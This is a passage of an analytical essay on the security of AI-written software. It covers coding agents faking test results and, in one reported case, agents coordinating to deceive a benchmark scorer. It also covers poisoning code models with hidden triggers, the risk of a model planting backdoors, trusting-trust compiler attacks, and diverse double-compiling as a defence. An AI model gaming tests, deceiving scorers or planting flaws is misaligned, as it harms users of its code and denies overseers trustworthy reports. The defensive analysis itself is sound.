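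Low rates can also add up over a large project. Claude wrote its C compiler in nearly 2,000 sessions. If agents cheated in 0.8% of them, that would be 16 sessions, and one bad change may be enough to break a payment limit. (Ordinary sessions may offer fewer opportunities to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios do, in which case the number would be lower.)

An agent's instructions also affect whether it cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before they could learn to do so from each other. Agents that have to keep working until a test suite passes, as Bun's did, are in a similar position. Faisal reports that agents have also targeted a scorer outside an experiment on cheating. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be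 isolated during a cybersecurity benchmark exchanged more than 70,000 messages in search of ways to deceive its automatic scorer.

Developers can look for cheating by running tests that the agent never saw, checking whether it edited the test files, or having another model read its work. Gabor and colleagues found that a model was very good at spotting clear cases and that hidden tests added little. In the payment example, though, a single hidden test using $75,000 would be enough to catch the cheating. Models can also miss cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a model to read the full record of agents' reasoning and actions in its evaluations, and it treats the resulting counts of cheating as lower bounds.

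### Tampering from outside

An attacker can influence the code a model writes without access to the project. One way is to put bad examples into the model's training data. In 2024, Yan and colleagues demonstrated this on code-completion models with a method called CodeBreaker. They used GPT-4 to rewrite vulnerable code so that it still worked but security scanners no longer flagged it, then added it to the models' fine-tuning data. When a trigger appeared in a programmer's file, the models suggested code with the same disguised flaws. Scanning a model's output is therefore a weak defence against this kind of attack.

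An attacker may not need to control much of the training data. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic and two British institutes reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a hidden response in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. However, the models only learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and they were far smaller than the ones that write compilers. Making a leading model write a working executor with one well-hidden flaw would be a much bigger step.

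Flaws can also enter more directly through packages, the published code that most programs depend on. An agent that installs a package brings in whatever that package contains. Models also sometimes name packages that don't exist, and an attacker can then publish a harmful one under that name. In a 2025 study, Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 samples of code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models didn't exist. Those models are now old, and an agent that looks a package up before installing it should notice if it doesn't exist, but looking it up doesn't help once an attacker has published something under the name.

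A better defence is to apply the propose-then-execute design to the agent's own tools. The agent proposes a package, and ordinary code installs it only if its name, version and hash are on an approved list. This keeps out unapproved packages, but not flaws in approved ones such as the Brotli decoder that Bun shared with Node.js.

An attacker could also get insecure code accepted into one part of a project and wait for agents to copy it into others. Sun and colleagues point out that this attack would exploit the copying they measured, but they did not test it.

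### Flaws that a model plants for its own ends

A model with goals of its own might weaken an executor so that it, or some later model, could do things the executor would otherwise block. Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, the model that wrote the C compiler, lists backdoors in code among the ways the model might contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic judged the overall risk to be very low but not negligible. Two of its main reasons were that it had found no sign of consistent dangerous goals in the model, and that the model did not seem good enough at deception to have hidden such goals from Anthropic's tests. The second reason gets weaker as models improve, so the conclusion may not hold for the stronger models that have written code since.

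Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints from users about AI agents. A model labeled 15 of them "hidden backdoors" and 45 "test tampering". The project describes the complaints as reports, not verified events. They are very weak evidence about how often models plant backdoors, because users can report only what they notice and are likely to miss a well-hidden backdoor. Users may also call something a backdoor when the agent only left in a shortcut it had used for debugging.

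Cheating on tests may be a warning sign. Faisal mentions research Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Still, the obvious reason for an agent to fake a test result is to finish the task. Planting a flaw that will be useful months later requires a longer-term goal, and a high score on Gray Swan's test is not evidence that a model has one.

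### Changes that arrive faster than people can review them

An executor that people use keeps changing, and each change can introduce any of these problems. New features can break old ones, as they repeatedly did near the end of the C compiler project. An agent may face a new test it could cheat on, or it may need a new package, and a newer model may have replaced the one the developers evaluated. The traditional safeguard is for a second person to read each change before it goes in.

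*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines code review at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

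| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review in which a person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| A review by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end. The number without human review rose from about 11 to about 99, roughly a ninefold increase. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

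This company was unusually keen on AI, but there are similar signs elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI research code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those written with AI was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific people account for it. Among "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use.

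Reviewing AI-written code may also take more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. He et al. found no extra rounds at their company, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge.

Despite all this, reverts made up a slightly smaller share of the company's pull requests than before, and the share did not rise for individual developers after they started using AI. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence that lighter review did not let through a large number of serious errors, since people would have noticed many of them and reversed the changes.

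He and colleagues caution that developers may have used AI for safer changes, that the growing number of changes dilutes the share of reverts, and that neither reverts nor quick fixes capture every defect or outage. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they do not rule out slower damage.

For executors, the more important limitation is that people revert only the faults they find. The payment executor works correctly on every amount below about $43 million, so it could run for years before anyone had a reason to revert it. The revert figures are therefore fairly good evidence about ordinary mistakes, but they provide almost no evidence about backdoors, and neither do Bun's months of everyday use.

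### Telling a planted flaw from a mistake

A tired programmer might store payments in a 32-bit number by mistake, and a saboteur might do it deliberately because it looks like a mistake. The two programs could be identical, so reading the source would not reveal whether the flaw was planted. Some backdoors do leave clear evidence of intent, like the one in xz covered in a later section, whose author hid part of it in test files, but a careful saboteur would avoid leaving any.

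Honest mistakes can also look deliberate. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review insecure code the agents had just written, they identified the flaw about 70% of the time. A person who wrote a flaw they could recognise would look guilty. When asked to explain the code instead, the agents said about 77% of the time that they had followed other code in the project. That explanation alone would be weak evidence, since a dishonest model could give it too. It is believable here because the researchers had changed the other code themselves and seen the number of flaws change with it.

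Whether the flaw was a mistake or planted, developers need to store the amounts in a larger number type, add tests above the old limit, and search for the same error elsewhere. If they suspect sabotage, they should search more widely, because a saboteur may have left other kinds of flaws.

Whether a flaw was deliberate matters much more for deciding whether to trust the author's other work, but a single flaw is poor evidence of sabotage. Suppose that one in 10,000 security flaws in a model's code is deliberate, and that an attacker could use every deliberate flaw but only one in 20 accidental ones (both numbers are invented). Finding a flaw that an attacker could use would then raise the probability that it was deliberate from one in 10,000 to about one in 500. Several such flaws would be more suspicious, but less so than if they came from different programmers, because a model with a blind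 spot will repeat the same mistake.

Comparing many changes would give better evidence. Investigators could check whether one model's flaws help attackers more often than other models' flaws do on similar tasks, or whether they appear mainly in code that nobody was going to review. This requires knowing which model wrote each change, and projects often lose that information. Codex had opened more than 814,000 pull requests by July 2025, but *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* could attribute only 843 commits to it as of that October, because many projects combine an agent's commits into one when they merge them, which erases the agent's name.

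## Backdoors that live in build tools and not in source code

The flaws in the previous section were all in source code, so a careful enough reader could in principle have found them. A backdoor can also live in the binary of a build tool such as a compiler. Reviewers can then read all the source code of a program and its compiler and find nothing wrong, because the compiler binary adds the backdoor during the build. In a trusting-trust attack, the tool also inserts the backdoor into new copies of itself, so using it to rebuild itself from clean source doesn't remove the backdoor.

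### A warning from 1974

Karger and Schell, two US Air Force officers, were the first to publish the idea, in *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis* (1974). They examined Multics, a multi-user operating system that the Air Force wanted for classified work. They thought an attacker could best hide a backdoor by changing a program's binary, since the change would not appear in any source listing. But such a backdoor disappears when somebody recompiles the program. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) describes how the Pentagon's contract required the manufacturer, Honeywell, to deliver the source code so that the Pentagon could recompile the system.

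An attacker could get around that precaution through the compiler. Programmers had written most of the privileged core of Multics in a language called PL/I, and had written the PL/I compiler in PL/I too. An attacker could change the compiler to add a backdoor whenever it compiled part of the core, and to copy this change into any new version of itself that it compiled. Karger and Schell added in a footnote that an assembler would work just as well.

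They guessed that the compiler backdoor would cost perhaps five times as much as the attacks they had carried out. Those attacks had taken a total of 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time, so even five times all of that work would have taken one person about eight months. They also noted that a foreign agent would readily pay several hundred times more.

Karger and Schell tested whether a manufacturer would unknowingly distribute a backdoor simpler than the compiler one, which they did not build. They planted a harmless change in MIT's copy of Multics, and Honeywell passed it on to the Pentagon. Their report hinted at the change, but nobody found it until about a year after publication, when it returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors.

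### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made the idea famous in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He described a backdoor he had planted in the Unix C compiler and credited the idea to an Air Force document he could no longer trace.

The lecture explains how a compiler's binary can contain something that its source does not. Suppose programmers want the compiler to accept a new symbol for the vertical tab, which computers store as the number 11. They write 11 into the compiler's source and build a new binary. That binary accepts the symbol, so they can now replace the 11 in the source with the symbol itself. From then on, each compiler gets the number from the compiler that built it, and nobody can find it by reading the source.

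This is an ordinary way to develop a compiler. *Trusting Trust in 2026* (gvrooyen, 2026) gives a current example from the Rust compiler, which turns the symbol for a new line into the right number though that number appears nowhere in its source.

A backdoor can persist in the same way:

1. The attacker adds two rules to the compiler's source. The first makes the compiler recognise a target program and build it with a backdoor. The second makes the compiler recognise its own source and add both rules to the new binary.
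2. The attacker compiles the altered source with a normal compiler and installs the result as the official compiler.
3. The attacker deletes both rules from the source, which is now clean again.
4. Somebody rebuilds the compiler from the clean source. The installed binary recognises the source and puts both rules into the new compiler.
5. Somebody builds the target program from its own clean source and gets a version with the backdoor.

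Thompson targeted the program that checks passwords when users log in. The tampered compiler made it accept either the user's real password or a second one that Thompson knew. The second rule is probably the hardest part to picture, because it has to carry a complete copy of itself. Thompson therefore began the lecture with a puzzle from his student days, which was to write a program that prints its own source code.

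A tampered compiler could add an exception to the $50,000 limit when compiling the payment executor from the first section, even though the limit in the source code is correct. Anyone who rebuilt the executor with the same compiler could get a binary with the same hash, so the matching hashes would wrongly suggest that the binary matched its source.

### What happened at Bell Labs

Thompson kept the code for decades and sent it to the programmer Russ Cox, who asked for it in 2023. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (Cox, 2023) reports that it consists of 99 lines and a 20-line script, and that Thompson had finished it by June 1975. Cox ran it in a simulator of the old system and was surprised by how short and simple it was.

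Thompson had let another group at Bell Labs copy the tampered compiler. Accounts differ on whether that group noticed. Wheeler (2009) writes in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that nobody ever detected the attack. Cox compared many tellings and concluded that the group saw the compiler grow each time it compiled itself, and eventually ended up with a clean one. Cox also quotes Thompson as saying that the group broke the backdoor without finding out what it was.

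The group most likely noticed that the compiler was growing but never learned why. A bug in Thompson's code added one extra byte each time the compiler compiled itself. A more careful version would not have grown, and reading the compiler's source would not have exposed either version.

Attacks on compilers have also happened outside the laboratory. Wheeler describes Induc, a virus discovered in 2009 that altered installed copies of the Delphi compiler, which then infected every program they compiled. This is good evidence that attackers will target compilers, but weaker evidence about trusting trust, because Delphi was a commercial product that its users didn't rebuild from source, so the virus did not have to survive a rebuild.

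### When the source changes too much

Thompson's compiler recognised its own source by matching particular lines of text. If programmers had reworded those lines, the tampered compiler would have compiled the source like any other program and produced a clean binary. The backdoor would have disappeared without anyone knowing it had existed. Cox found that the backdoor could not have copied itself in the version of Unix released in June 1974, because of a small difference in the compiler's source file.

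| Compiler's source | Binary that compiles it | New compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Clean |
| Altered by the attacker | Clean | Tampered |
| Clean | Tampered, and recognises the source | Tampered |
| Clean, but heavily rewritten | Tampered, but no longer recognises the source | Clean |

Wheeler calls this weakness "fragility" and thinks it helps defenders less than it seems to. An attacker can have the compiler look for several patterns, so that one may still work after others fail. Programmers also rarely rewrite a compiler completely. The security writer Bruce Schneier states this assumption in *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, where he says the attack persists if programmers update the compiler's source without rewriting all of it.

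Researchers have documented few working examples of such a backdoor, so it is still unclear how long one would last in practice. Until recently, the known examples also depended on recognising source code.

### An attack through a tool that only trims programs

*Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, July 2026) describes an experiment that put a self-copying backdoor into strip, a small utility that removes unneeded information, such as function names, from finished programs. Strip neither reads nor produces source code.

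The experiment used NixOS, a version of Linux built from a large collection of recipes. Every such system needs a bootstrap seed, the ready-made binaries from which the rest is first built. The NixOS seed held about twenty programs, including a C compiler and strip. The build uses these to make new copies of the basic tools from source, then uses the new copies to make further ones. By default, it also runs strip on each program it builds, including each new copy of strip.

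Malka and colleagues assumed an attacker who could replace one program in the seed but could not change any source code or recipe. They identified three conditions that a tool must meet to carry the attack:

- The build relies on a ready-made copy of the tool before it builds the tool from source.
- An older copy of the tool modifies each newly built copy.
- The modified copy goes on to do the same job in later builds.

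Strip meets all three. The tampered copy in the seed put the backdoor into the first strip built from clean source, and that one passed it to the next. The last copy in the chain then put it into other programs. By then the finished build tools no longer referred to the seed, so a developer who checked which files the tools depended on would have found no trace of the seed.

The researchers built a complete graphical installer for NixOS this way. It contained 3,791 programs that a user could start from the command line, and 3,790 of them carried the backdoor, which only printed a message in this experiment. The exception was Firefox, whose build recipe turns off strip. The affected programs included ones written in C, Rust, Go and Python, because strip processes finished programs regardless of language. A tampered C compiler would directly affect only the programs it compiles.

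No package failed to build, partly because the researchers had designed the backdoor to print nothing during a build. They then ran NixOS's functional tests for the installer, which start a full virtual machine, use graphical applications and install the system from scratch, and none failed. Functional tests mostly check whether programs do what they should, so a program that also does something else can easily pass.

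The experiment removes the weakness in Thompson's version. A programmer could completely rewrite strip's source, and the old strip would still put the backdoor into the new one, because it works on the finished binary. This backdoor also makes some proposed remedies harder to apply. Malka and colleagues argue, for example, that rebuilding with a second compiler would miss the backdoor if the same strip handled both results. The next section examines this argument.

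### How far the result reaches

One objection is that none of this is new in principle. Thompson said in 1984 that he could have picked "any program-handling program", and gave an assembler, a loader and processor microcode as examples. Strip also fits that description. Malka and colleagues cite a 2004 talk by David Maynor, who argued that build tools in general could be the weak point but did not implement an example.

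The objection is right about the idea, but the contribution is the demonstration. Nobody had previously shown how many programs one tampered utility could reach in a real system, or whether the build would break along the way. The three conditions are also more useful to defenders than Thompson's phrase because they help separate the tools that could sustain the attack from those that couldn't. Malka and colleagues checked close to forty utilities that the NixOS build calls directly and found one other, patchelf, that meets all three conditions. The commands that copy finished programs into place might meet them too, depending on how each package installs itself. Others, such as make, which runs build commands, and tar, which unpacks archives, don't normally rewrite finished programs, so they can't pass on a backdoor this way.

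The result may not apply directly to other Linux distributions, which build their tools differently and may not run strip by default. The prototype also handled only certain kinds of program file on one processor family, though the researchers think they could remove those limits.

The more important assumption is that somebody has already tampered with the seed. A post on the NixOS forum, *Bootstrap-files updates amplifiy exploit of any package into exploit of every package*, offers some evidence that this was a weak point. It complained that developers had automated updates to the seed and that nobody was checking the hashes. Its author inferred this from a broken download address that no one else had noticed, which is suggestive but far from evidence that anyone had exploited the gap. NixOS developers have since replaced the ready-made archives on some platforms with a much smaller seed,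 according to a January 2026 discussion in their chat room, *Nixpkgs Stdenv*.

### When a model writes the compiler

When a model writes a backdoor into a program, the backdoor is in the source code. Reviewers may miss it, but they can read it, and they can remove it by deleting that code and rebuilding with clean tools. Thompson's lecture described a different kind of backdoor, but people sometimes use it as shorthand for any backdoor that involves AI. For example, a reader commented on Schneier's *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code* (2025) that the lecture had finally come true.

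A trusting-trust attack needs a tampered binary somewhere in the build history. When a model writes a new compiler, the risk of such an attack depends on which existing programs built it, because the new source by itself neither creates a tampered binary nor removes one.

Claude wrote its C compiler in Rust, so a Rust compiler had to build it, and an older Rust compiler had built that one. Anyone who had tampered with a Rust compiler years earlier could hardly have written a rule to recognise a C compiler that did not exist yet. New source therefore offers some protection against Thompson's version of the attack, but none against a tool like the tampered strip, which can alter programs its author has never seen. Carlini's demonstration also used GCC's assembler and linker, so a backdoor in either could have reached the finished kernel without touching Claude's code.

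Claude's compiler would also be a poor place for a backdoor that copies itself. It compiles C but is written in Rust, so it can't compile itself. A backdoor added to its binary would disappear the next time someone rebuilt the compiler with clean tools. This would change if developers rewrote it in C and began building each version with the previous one, as developers of many established compilers do.

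A model could still start an attack by writing the altered source needed for the first step. Wheeler notes that an attacker might get malicious source accepted into a compiler and remove it in a later version. Most projects now keep every past version of their code, so investigators could find the deleted lines if they knew to look. But if changes arrive faster than people can review them, reviewers would probably be less likely to notice the malicious lines before they were deleted.

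Light Blue Touchpaper's *ML models must also think about trusting trust* reports that a compiler can also insert a backdoor into a machine-learning model it compiles. A tampered compiler could conceivably affect a model that then writes flawed source for another compiler. This is conjecture, and it would be much harder to bring about than either step alone.

### Whether AI makes the attack easier

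Getting permission to replace the compiler's binary was usually harder than programming the attack. Thompson needed 99 lines of code, and Wheeler thought in 2009 that one knowledgeable person could write it, because computer science courses already taught how compilers work. AI has probably made the programming easier.

Karger and Schell thought this backdoor would be harder to build than others because it requires detailed knowledge of the compiler. Models can now supply much of that knowledge, since Claude was able to write a whole C compiler. An attacker would therefore probably need less expertise than before, and perhaps less effort to keep a backdoor working as a compiler changes. But there seems to be no published experiment that measures either effect, so any figure for how much easier the attack has become would be a guess.

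The effect on attackers' access is even less certain. gvrooyen expects AI coding to reduce the number of trivial packages that programs depend on, because small functions are now easy to write from scratch. That would close some routes for attackers, but gvrooyen thinks the model, the software around it and the material it reads all offer new ones. This opinion is plausible but has no data behind it. An agent that can install tools, run builds and publish the results already has much of the access that an attacker would otherwise need to obtain.

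AI-written compilers might also make a backdoor harder to notice. The group at Bell Labs had a clue because its compiler kept growing. Wheeler warns that programmers could mistake a malfunctioning backdoor for an ordinary compiler bug and work around it. That mistake is more likely with a compiler that has many ordinary bugs, such as Claude's. Jones (2026), in *An LLM generated C compiler*, tested a model-written compiler of about the same size and found that at least one of its optimisations did nothing, even though the source contained code meant to perform it. A strange result caused by a backdoor would be hard to notice among faults like these.

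Most attackers would still have little reason to go to this trouble. Cox points out that there are far easier ways in, because people routinely run binaries that nobody has compared with their source and install strangers' code without reading it. The trusting-trust attack is a greater concern for a program whose owners have closed off those easier ways, such as a payment executor whose source several people have read line by line but all built with the same compiler.

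## Checking a compiler with a second compiler

The owners of that payment executor could compile their compiler's source with a different compiler and compare the result with the binary they use. But the two binaries would almost certainly differ even if nobody had tampered with either, because two compilers rarely produce the same machine code for a large program. No method can decide in every case whether two different binaries behave identically, and deciding this for a program as large as a compiler is usually very hard.

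Diverse double-compiling (DDC) avoids this problem by adding one more compilation, after which the binaries should match bit for bit. Henry Spencer suggested the idea in a very short online post in 1998. Wheeler named it, worked out its assumptions and tried it on real compilers.

### The two compilations

Take a compiler that compiles itself. Call its source *s*, the binary that people use *c*, and a second, unrelated compiler *t*. The tester does three things:

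1. Compile *s* with *t*. The result is the stage 1 binary.
2. Compile *s* again, this time with the stage 1 binary. The result is the stage 2 binary.
3. Compare stage 2 with *c*, bit for bit.

If C(*x*, *y*) means the result of compiling source *x* with compiler *y*, the test is whether C(*s*, C(*s*, *t*)) = *c*.

Stage 1 will normally differ from *c*, because a different compiler chose its machine code. But both are translations of *s*, so if nobody has tampered with them, they are the same program in two forms. Wheeler explains this with a tiny C program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two C compilers will turn it into different binaries, but both binaries must print 4. Stage 1 and *c* are themselves compilers, so they should output the same binary when they compile the same source. When *c* compiles *s*, it produces a copy of itself, so when stage 1 compiles *s*, it should also produce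 *c*.

(Wheeler's first paper on the method, *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* from 2005, lists stage 1 among the binaries that should match. The dissertation drops that requirement.)

Here is how the test would go with invented four-character hashes:

| Binary | Nobody has tampered | *c* is tampered | *c* and *t* carry the same attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c*, the compiler in use | 7a31 | b94d | b94d |
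| *s* compiled with *c* | 7a31 | b94d | b94d |
| Stage 1: *s* compiled with *t* | e05c | e05c | f216 |
| Stage 2: *s* compiled with stage 1 | 7a31 | 7a31 | b94d |
| Does stage 2 match *c*? | Yes | No | Yes |

In the middle column, the tampered compiler reproduces itself exactly, so rebuilding it from its own source does not reveal the tampering. Stages 1 and 2 match the clean case because the tampered compiler was not used to build them. The mismatch between 7a31 and b94d reveals the attack.

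The last column shows the case that DDC misses. The second compiler adds the backdoor to stage 1, and stage 1 adds it to stage 2. To escape detection, the attack in *t* must produce exactly the same final binary as the attack in *c*. If *t* had a different backdoor that affected *s*, the hashes would differ and the tester would start investigating.

Wheeler recommends first compiling *s* with *c* to check that *c* can reproduce itself. A tampered compiler can pass this check, but if *c* fails, the tester is probably missing some detail of how the developers built it, and that alone would make DDC fail.

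Even if *t* is good enough for this test, it may be slow, produce slow programs, or lack features that people need. More importantly, if people used *t* for everything, an attacker would only have to tamper with *t*. With DDC, the attacker has to tamper with both compilers, and outsiders can run the test on a binary that is already in use.

### When a different compiler built the binary

Many released compiler binaries were built by a different compiler, such as an older version or a compiler for another language. Wheeler calls the compiler that built *c* its parent. The tester compiles the parent's source, *p*, with *t* in stage 1, uses the result to compile *s* in stage 2, and compares the stage 2 output with *c* as before. In the self-compiling case, *p* and *s* are the same.

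Claude's C compiler is written in Rust, so checking it requires this general version. Here *s* would be Claude's code and *p* the source of the Rust compiler, so *t* would have to be a second compiler that can compile the Rust compiler. The general version also handles loops, such as a Java compiler written in C and a C compiler written in Java that compile each other.

The tester now has two sets of source code to check. An attacker could put a self-copying backdoor into the source of version 2 of a compiler and remove it from the source of version 3. When the developers use version 2 to build version 3, they get a tampered binary from clean source. A tester who follows the real build history will compile version 2's source in stage 1, which puts the backdoor into the resulting compiler too, so the final binaries will match.

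Wheeler calls this a "pop-up" attack. Reading the source of versions 1 and 3 would not reveal it, so somebody has to examine every change in between, which is a lot of reviewing for a project that changes as fast as Bun. He also advises running DDC on each release before anyone uses it to compile the next one.

### What Wheeler proved

Wheeler wrote the argument in formal logic and used a program called prover9 to find three proofs. A separate program, ivy, then checked each step.

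The most important proof establishes that if stage 2 equals *c*, then *c* corresponds exactly to *s*: the binary does what the source specifies, and nothing more, less or different. It relies on these conditions:

- The second compiler translates the parent's source accurately. It can be full of bugs and even backdoors, provided that none of them affects this one program.
- The parent's source describes a compiler that would translate *s* accurately. This condition fails in a pop-up attack.
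- The environment is trustworthy. This covers the computers, operating systems and other tools that run the two compilations, which must not alter the results.
- The comparison is trustworthy too. The tester must obtain the real *c*, and the program that compares the files must report honestly whether they are equal.

The second proof shows that stage 2 will equal *c* if the developers built *c* from *s* as they claim, the parent's binary corresponds to its source, and the program described by that source is deterministic. Here, deterministic means that the program gives the same output every time it compiles *s*, on every system used in the test. Compilers can fail this condition by using random numbers, letting threads finish in an unpredictable order, or sorting items by memory address. The second compiler doesn't have to be deterministic, because only stage 2 has to match *c*.

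Wheeler's third proof supports the second. It derives the condition about the parent's binary from the assumption that an uncorrupted earlier compiler translated the parent's source accurately.

The first proof doesn't use determinism, although people often list it as a general requirement of DDC. If an erratic compiler produces a match, the match is still meaningful. Without determinism, the tester just gets false alarms. A mismatch means that at least one condition of the second proof is false, but it doesn't show which one. The cause could be a backdoor or a forgotten compiler setting.

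The proofs settle the logic, so the remaining doubt is whether their conditions hold in a particular test. The hardest condition to establish is that the second compiler is free of the same attack. Wheeler (2023), in *Blog post about a talk by Ken Thompson and the original Trusting Trust attack finally released*, puts the requirement more loosely: the compilers should be trustworthy or at least unlikely to share a compromise. Testers can make a shared attack less likely by choosing a compiler that comes from a different organisation, predates the one they are testing, or runs on another operating system and processor. They can also repeat the test with several compilers, so an attacker would need to have tampered with all of them. Even so, the dissertation says a successful test is more like a legal proof than a mathematical one.

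### Tests on four compilers

Wheeler's first test, published in 2005, checked tcc, a small C compiler, using GCC as the second compiler. The binaries did not match at first, and it took a lot of work to find the two causes, neither of them malicious.

One cause was a bug in how tcc converted certain small negative numbers, a conversion that tcc's own source relied on. A copy of tcc built with GCC stored some instructions in three bytes, as tcc's author intended, while a copy built with tcc stored equivalent six-byte versions. The other cause was that tcc used ten bytes for a certain type of number but saved twelve, and the last two contained whatever was in memory at the time. Wheeler changed tcc's source to avoid both problems, and the binaries then matched.

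GCC had also started the chain of compilers that led to the tcc binary, so a backdoor in GCC could have reached both sides of the comparison. This would have been a serious weakness if Wheeler had been trying to show that tcc had no backdoor, but he was only testing whether the procedure worked. The test did show that DDC is sensitive enough to fail over harmless differences of a few bytes.

The second test used two small Lisp compilers by Goerigk, one untampered and one containing a trusting-trust attack. Both produced identical code for a factorial program, and both could reproduce themselves from the same clean source. But when they compiled a stub login program containing the message "This is the CORRECT login", the tampered compiler changed "CORRECT" to "INCORRECT". DDC produced a binary that matched the untampered compiler, not the tampered one. Wheeler then compared the two compilers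 line by line and quickly found the code that detected the login program. The comparison was quick because these compilers produce short lists of readable instructions, and it would be much harder with a large compiler.

For the third test, Wheeler wanted a compiler that people used for serious work, so he chose GCC, with Intel's C compiler as *t*. He had hoped to test the GCC binary that came with Fedora, a version of Linux, but its developers had not recorded enough detail to rebuild it exactly. He therefore built and tested his own binary of GCC 3.0.4. He picked this old version because Intel's compiler couldn't easily compile several newer ones.

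Again the binaries differed at first. GCC stored the name of the folder where Wheeler had built it, so both builds had to use the same folder name. GCC's build instructions also copied one library from the first stage to the second instead of rebuilding it, so the finished compiler contained code generated by two different compilers. After a long search and a change to the build, all seven files matched, including the main C compiler of about 6.2 million bytes.

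This is good evidence that DDC can work on a large compiler, but it doesn't show that the GCC binaries people were using in 2009 were clean, because Wheeler tested one he had just built. He also left the assembler, linker and operating system out of the test.

Of these compilers, only the tiny Lisp one contained an actual attack. In *Improving Trust in Software through Diverse Double-Compiling and Reproducible Builds*, Skrimstad (2018) planted a self-copying backdoor in the compiler for Go, a language that many companies use, and then detected it with DDC. When two starting compilers lead to different results, the tester doesn't know which to suspect, so Skrimstad extended the method to use three. If two of them lead to the same final binary and the third doesn't, the third is the likely source of the problem.

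In a student project at the Swedish university KTH, Christensen automated DDC so that it can run in routine software builds, and released a "hardened" version of tcc as an installable package (*Diverse Double-Compiling in a CI/CD environment*). Malka and colleagues mention another use in Camlboot, which rebuilds the OCaml language's tools from a series of simple implementations and checks the result by diverse compilation. These are all research projects, so they are better evidence that DDC is practical than that compiler developers routinely use it.

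### Flaws that pass the test

A match doesn't show that the source is correct. Suppose a model writes a compiler whose source mistakenly makes compiled programs compare only the lowest 32 bits of large numbers. The payment executor would then approve the payment of nearly $43 million even if its own source stored the amount correctly. DDC would normally still report a match, because *c* and stage 2 would both contain the mistake that the source specifies. It would catch the mistake only if the compiler's own source happened to depend on the feature that the compiler got wrong, as tcc's did.

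A flaw that a model deliberately planted in the source would also pass. DDC rules out a backdoor that exists only in the binary, so reviewers can look for problems in the source and trust that nothing has been added in the binary. That is a big improvement if people review the source, but a much smaller one if nobody has time to.

Each match also covers only one source and one binary. Wheeler suggests publishing the hashes of both so that users can check that they have the binary somebody tested. A tampered operating system could supply a clean file for the comparison while running a different one. The tester can prevent this by shutting that system down and reading the file from its disk on another computer.

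Only people with access to the source can run the test. A company that sells a closed compiler could let a trusted outside organisation run it and publish the hashes. Customers would then know that the binary matches some source code, but they still couldn't see what that code contains.

### Would DDC catch the tampered strip?

Malka and colleagues, who hid a self-copying backdoor in the utility strip, argue that DDC would miss it because DDC replaces the compiler but not strip. The same tampered strip would process the binaries on both sides of the comparison and add the same backdoor to each, so the binaries would still match. Critics have replied that Wheeler's method lets the tester replace the entire environment, including strip.

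Wheeler's text supports the critics on what the method can do. A tampered strip that alters the results breaks the condition that the environment is trustworthy, so none of the proofs would apply to the test that Malka and colleagues describe. If the environment is suspect, Wheeler says the tester should widen the definition of "compiler" to include every tool that needs checking, add their source to *s*, and run DDC on a different, trusted system. His examples include assemblers, linkers and the operating system, and strip clearly belongs with them.

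To include strip in the test, the tester would use outside tools to build both the compiler and strip from source in stage 1, then use these new tools to build everything again in stage 2. The outside tools don't need to include a version of strip. Strip only removes unneeded information, so the tester could leave the stage 1 binaries unstripped, and they would be larger but behave the same. The stage 2 strip would then be clean, and it would not match the tampered strip from the original system.

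But the criticism does apply to the way people are likely to run DDC. Wheeler treated GCC's assembler, linker and other helper programs as outside the test, and both sides ran on the same kind of system. A backdoor in one of those programs could have cancelled out as Malka and colleagues describe. The dissertation lists testing a whole operating system and using a more varied environment as future work.

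Widening the test also takes more work. The NixOS seed held about twenty programs, and each one the tester includes adds more source to review and more harmless differences to track down. A single library held up the GCC test for a long time. Malka and colleagues are therefore right that replacing only the compiler would miss their attack, but they wrongly treat this as a limit of DDC itself.

### AI-written compilers as second compilers

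DDC needs a second compiler that can handle the source, and many languages may not have one. In an online discussion, a reader doubted that different compilers have independent authors. Wheeler (2013), in *Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC) counters "trusting trust"*, replied that they mostly do, and that anyone still worried could write their own compiler for the test. That used to be a lot of work, but Claude has now written a C compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000, which many organisations could afford.

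The second compiler has to compile only one program, the parent's source, but it has to do so accurately. According to the dissertation, this means:

- It must support every language feature that the source uses, including non-standard extensions. It can leave out everything else in the language.
- It must respect any unwritten assumptions in the source, for example about the order in which a program evaluates the parts of an expression.
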